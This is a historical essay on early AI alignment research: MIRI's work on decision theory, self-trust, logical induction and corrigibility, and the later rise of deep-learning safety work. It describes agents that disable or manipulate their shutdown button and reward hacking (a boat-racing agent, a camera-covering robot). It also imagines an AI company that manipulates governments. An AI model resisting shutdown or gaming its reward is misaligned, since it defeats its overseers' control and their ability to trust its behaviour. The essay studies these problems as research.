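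In *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 MIRI post, Soares turned the chess lesson into a method for choosing research problems. He asked what would remain unsolved even if the challenge "were far simpler", for instance with unlimited computing power and a trivial goal. Of these problems, he kept those that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Deception met the last criterion because a deceptive AI could not be trusted to fix it, whereas an AI would have its own reasons to improve its vision.

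His example was a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to robotic factories, whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He compared it with a program that answers questions about pictures. An indestructible box shows the program a picture and a question, then scores its answer. With enough computing power, the program can consider every computer program up to some length as an explanation of the box. It discards those that do not fit what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the answers that the remaining programs predict will score well. This is a limited version of AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would probably be to break it open and make it give full marks forever.

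In the diamond problem, the computer receives no score. It has to search its own model of the world for carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and choose the plan that leads to the most of them. It also has to keep the same goal when it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles and its old model was wrong. According to Soares, nobody knew how to write this program for a computer of any size.

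He concluded that AI has two kinds of open problems, those that people can solve in principle but not yet in practice, and those that nobody can solve even in principle. He called deep learning a powerful and exciting tool for the first kind, which people already knew how to solve by brute force. He thought those problems mattered for making AI more capable but were a lower priority for making it safe. That judgment seems to have kept MIRI's researchers away from deep learning more than any doubt that neural networks would work.

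MIRI had become more cautious about forecasting since 2008. Soares did not commit to one kind of AI software, and he expected the answers to his questions to be useful whatever design people used, although he thought a highly reliable system would need some parts built from the ground up for safety. Soares and Fallenstein warned that people might reach superintelligence through poorly understood shortcuts, and that the resulting systems were unlikely to share human interests. The charge that MIRI expected the wrong kind of AI is therefore weaker against these documents than against Yudkowsky's 2008 essays. This caution does not answer the charge of misdirected effort, because a theory of reliable agents only helps if the people building AI can apply it.

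In the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before advanced AI. The reader thought the two had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein granted in the agenda that practice has often come before theory, but argued that theory has to come first when mistakes can cost lives, and that people would regret lacking a mature theory if they needed one in a few decades. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't settle what to work on first. Neural networks already existed in 2014, and somebody could have experimented on them while others did the mathematics.

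Soares also appealed to history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of computation before anyone had built a modern computer. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its foundations after centuries in which mathematicians' reasoning had led to paradoxes. These examples show that such work can succeed, but not how often it fails. At the time MIRI had three people on its research team, so it could have done only a limited amount of research on neural networks itself, whatever its members believed.

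### Decision theory

The usual rule for rational choice is to work out what would happen if one took each available action, then take the one with the best expected result (the average of the possible results, weighted by probability). MIRI's researchers worried about the first step. A program in a fixed situation will take exactly one action, so to evaluate the others, it has to reason about a situation in which it outputs something that it does not output.

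Philosophers had argued about a related puzzle since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a problem invented by the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time sets out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected them to take both. The player chooses after the predictor leaves. Players who take only the opaque box get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Players who take both get 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

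Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, and taking both always adds $1,000, so it takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its action as evidence about what the boxes contain and takes only one, but the same reasoning leads to bad choices in other problems. Suppose that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent might give up smoking just to avoid evidence that it has the gene.

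Good predictors of people are rare, but anyone with a program's source code can predict the program. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copy always makes the same choice as the program, so mutual cooperation is the best possible result. A causal agent ignores the connection between its choice and the copy's, and defects. A theory that takes this connection into account still has to define what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether a program counts if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or if it makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time.

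Wei Dai, a cryptographer who wrote on LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation it might meet, as if it had not yet observed anything, and then sticks to it. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

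Yudkowsky and Soares published functional decision theory in 2017. A functional agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function. It picks the output that would have the best result if everything computing that function produced the same output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the player also computes the function, so the agent takes one box and finds it full. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's copy computes it too, so the agent cooperates. In the smoking problem, the function has no effect on anyone's genes, so the agent keeps smoking.

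MIRI proved little about these theories. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2014 paper by Daniel Hintze for the claim that updateless decision theory systematically outperforms causal decision theory. Comparisons like those above assume that somebody has already told the agent which parts of the world depend on its decision. To work this out for itself, the agent would need an account of what would be true if a fixed program gave a different output, which Soares and Fallenstein listed as an open problem. Ordinary logic doesn't provide one, because anything follows from a false mathematical statement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gave the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly explain what would follow if the theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, "1 would equal 2" is a logically valid answer.

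### Trusting a successor

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a goal unchanged in a system that modifies itself was fairly straightforward in theory. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which proved that the obvious method fails. An AI cannot check a smarter replacement by predicting everything it will do, because if the AI could predict all that, the replacement would be no smarter. It has to approve the replacement's way of reasoning in general.

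In the simplest model, the agent takes an action only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. The proof must be in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It can reason that if the successor takes an action, then S proves that the action will achieve the goal. To conclude that the action will work, the agent must also reason that whatever S proves is true, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out this step.

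Write □φ for the statement "S proves φ". Any system strong enough for arithmetic can express such statements by encoding proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

If S proves (□φ → φ), then S proves φ.

In other words, S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. If φ is a contradiction, such as 1 = 2, then □φ → φ amounts to the statement that S is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

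For the parent agent, φ is the statement "if the successor takes action b, the goal comes about". To trust the successor, the parent must prove □φ → φ for every action b that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it could have approved itself, so it gains nothing from a smarter successor. Adding the principle to S as an axiom would make S inconsistent, because if S proved □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

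One workaround is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. Let S+1 be S plus the assumption that whatever S proves is true, let S+2 be S+1 plus the same assumption about S+1, and so on. An agent with S+1 can approve a successor with S, but each generation then has to be weaker than the last. An agent that starts at S+100 can pass on its goal a hundred times, and its final descendant cannot trust any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved, and they had no satisfactory version for agents that reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

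Some of this research led to working software. In a 2015 paper reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar added a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" to HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They had to assume that an enormous kind of infinite number exists, which standard mathematics cannot prove.

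All of this applies to an agent that acts only when it has a proof in a formal system. Real AI programs did not make decisions that way, as MIRI's researchers acknowledged. Soares and Fallenstein started with formal logic because engineers rely on it when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They expected an AI to want the same reliability before it rewrote itself.

### Cooperation by proof

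Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a single round of the game between two programs that can read each other's source code. For example, each program might get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it would get 3 points and the other would get none.

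An older solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Nobody can exploit it, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding one comment to the code of one copy makes the other defect. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is no better, because two programs that try this will simulate each other forever.

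FairBot instead cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation fits this rule, but mutual defection seems to fit it equally well, since each program would defect if there were no proof that the other cooperates.

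Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
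4. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).

Step 4 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of φ, so Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs therefore find the proof they search for and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev had discovered the result earlier, in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, so it works for FairBots in different programming languages and even for some that use different formal systems.

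FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. To check the second condition, it needs a system stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against the program that always defects because no proof exists that this program cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove.

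Barasz and colleagues then asked whether any program of this kind is the best, and ran into several obstacles. For almost any sensible program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it. For example, PrudentBot does badly against a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with one that always defects.

The same theorem can also make an agent act foolishly. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Let φ be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The agent takes the five if it can prove φ, and otherwise takes the ten. If φ has a proof, the agent takes the five and gets $5. The claim about the ten is then also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. This argument proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, φ is therefore provable, and the agent takes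 the smaller bill. This failure is one reason MIRI's researchers wanted a better account of what would happen if an agent took an action that it doesn't take.

Barasz and colleagues' main theorems assume that each program has the other's complete source code and can search through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends them to programs with limited computing power, and a version appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that a proof-searching FairBot also cooperates with a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the move, but occasionally cooperates without simulating, so that the simulations end. The FairBot argument appeared again in an appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task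 Solving* (December 2025).

### Logical uncertainty

People rarely have proofs of the things they need to know, so an agent that waits for proof will seldom act. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with a question about a digit of pi so far along that nobody could compute it. The sensible answer is that each digit from 0 to 9 has a 10 percent chance, but this violates standard probability theory, in which a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

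Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that have not had time to work everything out. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price every day and must buy or sell shares at that price. If it thinks φ is 75 percent likely, the price is 75 cents. Meanwhile, a process like a community of mathematicians publishing proofs gradually establishes which statements are theorems.

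A trader exploits the market if the plausible value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit its prices. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out its trades for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would not meet this criterion, because a trader could buy one share a day, spending a limited amount before the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents a day from then on.

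Some trader can exploit any pattern that a fast program can find, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices converge and that their limits obey the laws of probability. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, a logical inductor learns to expect one of those outputs from the nth run by day n, even if that run would take far longer than n days.

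The main theorem is that a computer can meet the standard, and the proof gives an algorithm that does. The algorithm numbers all the efficient traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, and makes versions of each with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, stopping any trade that could put a version further in debt than its budget allows. It combines these versions into one giant trader, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the giant one could too. On day n, the algorithm finds prices at which the giant trader cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The giant trader's total gains therefore stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1, so it cannot exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

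Such prices exist only because Garrabrant and colleagues required each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Without this restriction, a trader could profit at any price from the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader would buy its shares. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and the trader would sell them. With continuous orders, a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. The restriction also allows a logical inductor to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is progress on the problem of self-trust, but only for beliefs, because the algorithm does not make decisions.

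The algorithm is impractical to run. To test one list of prices, it checks every way of labeling the relevant sentences true or false. For 100 sentences there are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways, and it may have to test a great many lists every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" but give no exact figure, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm goes through traders and prices. They also proved that no computable function can predict, for every theorem, how long its price will take to get close to $1. Such a function would let a computer decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to concentrate on an important question.

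Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical induction for practical use. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out exactly. Practical machine learning programs use the same basic idea when they combine the predictions of many models, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity. The researchers hoped logical induction would lead to practical methods in a similar way. People who work on the subject still think highly of the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature".

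### The shutdown button

MIRI's researchers used the word "corrigibility" for an agent's willingness to let people correct it. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, studies the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if somebody presses the button. It should not try to cause or prevent the press, and any helpers or successors it builds should behave the same way.

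By default, an agent that maximizes its expected score has a reason to disconnect its shutdown button. Suppose its normal work is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 50 points on average. If disconnecting it loses 1 point, doing so is worth 99, so the agent disconnects it. The designers could make shutting down worth more than 100 points, but then the agent would have a reason to get somebody to press the button.

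Armstrong proposed to make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. After a press, the designers add a bonus of N − H to the agent's score, where N is the score it expects from an action if nobody presses the button and H is the score it expects if somebody does. In the example the bonus is 100 points, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0 + 100) = 100. Because disconnecting it is still worth only 99, the agent leaves it alone.

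The algebra also exposes the flaw. If p is the chance of a press, the expected score of an action is now

(1 − p)N + p(H + N − H) = N.

The agent ranks its actions only by how well they turn out if nobody presses the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If disconnecting the button gained 1 point instead of losing 1, the agent would disconnect it, and it would build helpers without buttons whenever doing so scored slightly higher. It may not be indifferent to the press either. N averages only over the cases in which nobody presses the button, so an agent could raise N by arranging for a press whenever things went badly.

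Soares, Armstrong and their coauthors could not show that any method they examined met all of their conditions. They left the problem open, and their result does not rule out a solution. They assumed an agent that maximizes a fixed score and foresees the consequences of its actions, but the problem does not depend on formal proof or unlimited computing power. Any system that plans toward a goal may do better by staying switched on, so this problem is the easiest part of the agenda to apply to other kinds of AI.

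### The rocket analogy

By 2018 Yudkowsky had often been told that this mathematics did not look like AI. He answered with *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world where engineers have learned to build aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at an institute that wants to find out how to get a rocket to the Moon, and Alfonso cannot understand why her colleagues spend their time on imaginary cannonballs. One question they study is how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth and keeps returning to its starting point, which they call "tiling positions", a play on "tiling agents". Beth knows that rockets differ from cannonballs, but she thinks that people who cannot say where a cannonball would go, even with no weather or fuel to worry about, have no hope of aiming a rocket at the Moon.

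An earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, used the same analogy to distinguish MIRI's research from other safety work. In the analogy, engineers launch the rocket without an explosion, others choose the landing site, and MIRI works out how to reach it.

The dialogue is a good answer to people who think a simplified problem must be useless, but it is a weaker defense of these particular simplifications. Readers know that the same laws of gravity govern cannonballs and rockets, so they know Beth is working on the right problem, but Beth could not have been sure. MIRI's researchers were in her position, and they had no comparable law connecting agents that search for proofs with neural networks that learn from data.

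## 2010–2018: Who began safety research on deep learning

While MIRI's mathematicians studied agents that search for proofs, others were building agents from neural networks. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, led much of this work. The Singularity Institute played a small part in the company's beginnings.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

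Legg came from the institute's circles. He had written his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. Richard Ngo, who later worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes him in *What just happened?* (2026) as an early LessWronger who gave talks warning about the risks of AI. In a 2009 talk, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 because algorithms were improving, more data was coming online and computers were getting faster. When a listener asked how to stop it from doing harm, Legg giggled and repeated the question. Sebastian Mallaby, author of the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, told Ferriss (*Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, 2026) that this talk led to the company's founding. Legg was counting on data and hardware while Yudkowsky was counting on about ten missing insights, so people close to the institute disagreed about how AI would arrive.

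Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. He spoke there in August 2010. He proposed to find out how the brain processes information and write software that learns in a similar way. He rejected both symbolic AI and attempts to copy the brain's physical wiring.

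According to *Book Review*, millicosm's blog post about Mallaby's history, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced both men to Thiel. Business Insider reports that at a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis, who knew that Thiel loved chess, opened with a remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel met DeepMind's founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, though Mallaby's figure is $2 million for half the company. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a donor to MIRI, wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent.

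*Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same history, quotes Mallaby as saying that "Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd". He had been set on building powerful AI since he was 17, and he went to the Summit to raise money. But Mallaby also says that most people in 2010 thought a company like DeepMind was crazy, and Thiel's money came through the Summit, which the institute ran.

DeepMind became a deep learning company within three years. In December 2013 its researchers presented neural networks that had learned to play Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. Google bought DeepMind the next month for $600 million. Hodson reports that the two companies had signed an agreement to put any general AI that DeepMind built under a governing panel called the Ethics Board.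 DeepMind had not yet published any research on how to make such a system safe.

### What people could study by 2013

Safety experiments on neural networks need networks that do something interesting. Researchers had such networks after the image-recognition result of 2012 and soon began to examine how the networks work and fail. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University traced the activity of units inside an image network back to the parts of the picture that had caused it. Some units responded to edges and textures, while units in deeper layers responded to things like dogs' faces. Zeiler and Fergus used these findings to improve the network. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had treated the opacity of neural networks as hard to change, but the two researchers partly reduced it within about a year of the 2012 result.

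In December 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues found a way to make image networks mislabel photographs. They started with a photograph that a network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a different label of their choosing. The search used backpropagation to adjust the pixels instead of the network's weights. The changes were too small for people to notice, but they could make a network label a school bus an ostrich. Networks with a different layout, or trained on different photographs, also mislabeled many of the altered pictures.

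These pictures became known as adversarial examples. They are much better evidence than the story about the Army's tanks because anyone with a trained network could produce them and measure how often they worked. The researchers who found them wanted to understand neural networks and weren't worried about superintelligence. Nobody in the rationalist community had done the experiment, though by then it needed only a trained network and an ordinary optimization method.

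### An argument in October 2013

Two months earlier, three people who would soon help to start the field had met MIRI's leaders to tell them that their strategy was bad. MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page edited transcript the following January. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting because two friends kept complaining to him about MIRI. The friends were Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, represented the institute. MIRI described the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlapped with the rationalists.

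Muehlhauser did not expect AI to follow MIRI's designs. He said in MIRI's transcript that the easiest and fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He compared MIRI's work to autopilot software, which engineers structure quite differently from a program that only has to solve a problem cheaply. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing results to somebody else's project thirty years later, and wanted a project that had been careful from the start. So by 2013 MIRI's director had a fairly accurate forecast of how AI would be built, but MIRI was still deliberately working on something else.

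Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether, if Google built a very statistical vision system, "sort of like the neural network", he would put it inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to, as long as the system only formed beliefs about what it saw and didn't decide what to do. He was far more nervous about methods that pick whatever behavior scored best in the last thousand simulations. He called the machine learning of the time basically fine at its current power, but said he would be "much more worried" about the same algorithms on a moon-sized computer. This position differs from his 2008 essays and is closer to what happened, since companies went on to run much the same kind of algorithm on vastly more hardware.

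They disagreed most about evidence. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees only when new cases came from the same source as the tested ones. If someone draws a thousand balls from a barrel and all are good, the next one from that barrel is probably good too. He thought an AI that becomes superintelligent is drawing from another barrel, so the guarantee no longer applies. He gave his old example of an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, and later finds a way to produce smiles without people. Steinhardt and Amodei thought this implausible, because an AI with such a brittle picture of the world would have failed long before. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood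 its goal.

Yudkowsky thought "reality bites back" against false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal. Steinhardt agreed that getting the goal right was a real problem, but thought people would have plenty of incentive to solve it before AI became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years.

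Yudkowsky's claim about how few people would work on the problem stopped being true in less than three years. Steinhardt replied that some people were already working on it in a small way, and described research in which a program watches an expert drive and infers which kinds of road the driver prefers. Later in the meeting, Amodei suggested an AI that explains its output and gets feedback from people on whether the steps make sense. Both ideas grew into early papers on AI safety. Yudkowsky had already raised an objection that applies to Amodei's idea: if an AI learns which things people approve of, that category will include "all the ways you fool humans". The objection was a good one, and an experiment in 2017 ran into this problem almost immediately.

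The participants also disagreed about how to recruit academics. Amodei and Steinhardt thought describing a problem in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get at least halfway to solving a problem before anyone else could take it on. In a second conversation three months later, Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser to talk about badly engineered systems and unacceptable software errors, since people increasingly relied on autonomous machines (MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but he said some people weren't excited by that framing.

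### From Puerto Rico to "Concrete Problems"

Academics began to take part in large numbers in January 2015. That month the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about superintelligence. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter came with a list of research topics that ranged from the effect of AI on jobs to the control of superhuman systems. MIRI's Yudkowsky, Soares and Muehlhauser were among those who commented on a draft of the list. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

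Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, responded that year with an essay for his colleagues in the field, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He hoped that other researchers would set out their own views. He treated AI safety as partly an ordinary engineering problem and partly something beyond that, and looked for research that people could do soon and that would serve the long-term goals.

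*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in June 2016, did this at length. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as harmful behavior that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system, and listed five problems that researchers could work on. They explained them with a cleaning robot:

1. *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nothing in its goal mentions vases.
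2. *Reward hacking.* The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers the mess up or switches off its camera.
3. *Scalable oversight.* The owner can't check everything the robot does. From a few corrections it has to learn to throw away candy wrappers and keep a dropped phone.
4. *Safe exploration.* The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
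5. *Distributional shift.* Habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

Several of these problems were old concerns of the institute. In 2013 Yudkowsky had called distributional shift a change of context. Reward hacking is close to the smiling-faces example, which Amodei and Steinhardt had found implausible at the time. Half a year after the paper, Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a real case of reward hacking. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding its score, and it found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

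The presentation was new. Chris Olah, Amodei's co-author at Google, wrote in Olah, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that people had to ground their concerns in real machine learning research. The field wasn't eager for the hypothetical kind. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI that summer, and recalls in Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Steinhardt's advice to MIRI had been sound, because a cleaning robot got a hearing where a galaxy of smiley faces had not. (The same summer MIRI proposed its own agenda on machine learning, with eight research areas, in Taylor et al. (2016).)

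Also in June 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, published a second approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes down a reward and the program maximizes it. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998, a program watches somebody act and infers the reward they are after. But a robot that copied the goals of a person making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which both get the person's reward, though only the person knows what it is. The robot has to watch and ask to do well, and the person does well by teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that simply doing the task as well as possible is not always the best way for the person to teach.

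Later that year the same group applied the idea to the shutdown button that had defeated MIRI's researchers. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −6 points to its owner. If it acts, the average is 2 points, and if it switches itself off it gets 0. If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner allows the action only when it is worth 10, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Writing U for the unknown value, waiting is never worse for the robot, because

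E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it weakens if the owner makes mistakes. In a 2017 paper for MIRI, Ryan Carey gave examples in which a programming error leads such a robot to ignore its owner. Neither side of this exchange trained a deep network, but MIRI and academic researchers were arguing about the same small mathematical model, which they had seldom done before.

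### Christiano's change of approach

Paul Christiano worked on both logic and deep learning safety. Ngo dates his activity on LessWrong to 2010. He co-authored the FairBot paper, and at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 he worked on a system of probabilistic logic that can describe its own probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved that no consistent logical system of the usual kind can define truth for its own statements. Christiano, Yudkowsky and two others showed that a system can come arbitrarily close if it assigns probabilities to statements and is allowed tiny errors about those probabilities. When Karnofsky asked in October 2013 what Christiano was doing, Muehlhauser said he was turning this result into a journal article. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021).

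In November 2016, Paul Christiano published his case for what he called prosaic AI alignment. He argued that people might build general AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. A large neural network could plausibly do what people do quickly and without reflection, and it might do the rest if it were combined with simple extras such as memory and trained with some variant of reinforcement learning. He did not claim that this would happen, but he thought anyone who could not imagine it probably lacked imagination.

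If it did happen, nobody would know how to make the result safe. Reinforcement learning is good at maximizing things that are easy to measure. Christiano imagined an automated company trained to maximize profit, which might make cheaper products but might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. Existing laws would be enough while such companies were weak, but once they were stronger than their owners and the police, nobody could make them pursue what anyone wanted. Some builders could agree to keep their systems weak, but whoever broke the agreement would have an advantage.

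Christiano also argued against waiting. In the prosaic case, people already know roughly what the AI will look like, so they lack the usual excuse for putting off safety work on a future technology. Building it also won't teach them much that they need for safety, so if they can make no progress now, they are in trouble and should find that out. This argument also answers much of MIRI's 2014 case for doing theory first, which rested on the lack of any AI to study.

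MIRI's researchers held back for a different reason. They thought that making prosaic AI safe was probably impossible, and that people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence before they built it. Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to establish, because they cover every method anyone might think of, and that nobody had an argument nearly strong enough. Even if the claim was true, governments and companies would have to agree not to build such systems, and they would need good evidence first. On this argument, pessimists had nearly as much reason as optimists to work on neural networks.

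I think this is the hardest argument for defenders of MIRI's early priorities to answer, though it doesn't settle how a small group of mathematicians should have spent its time.

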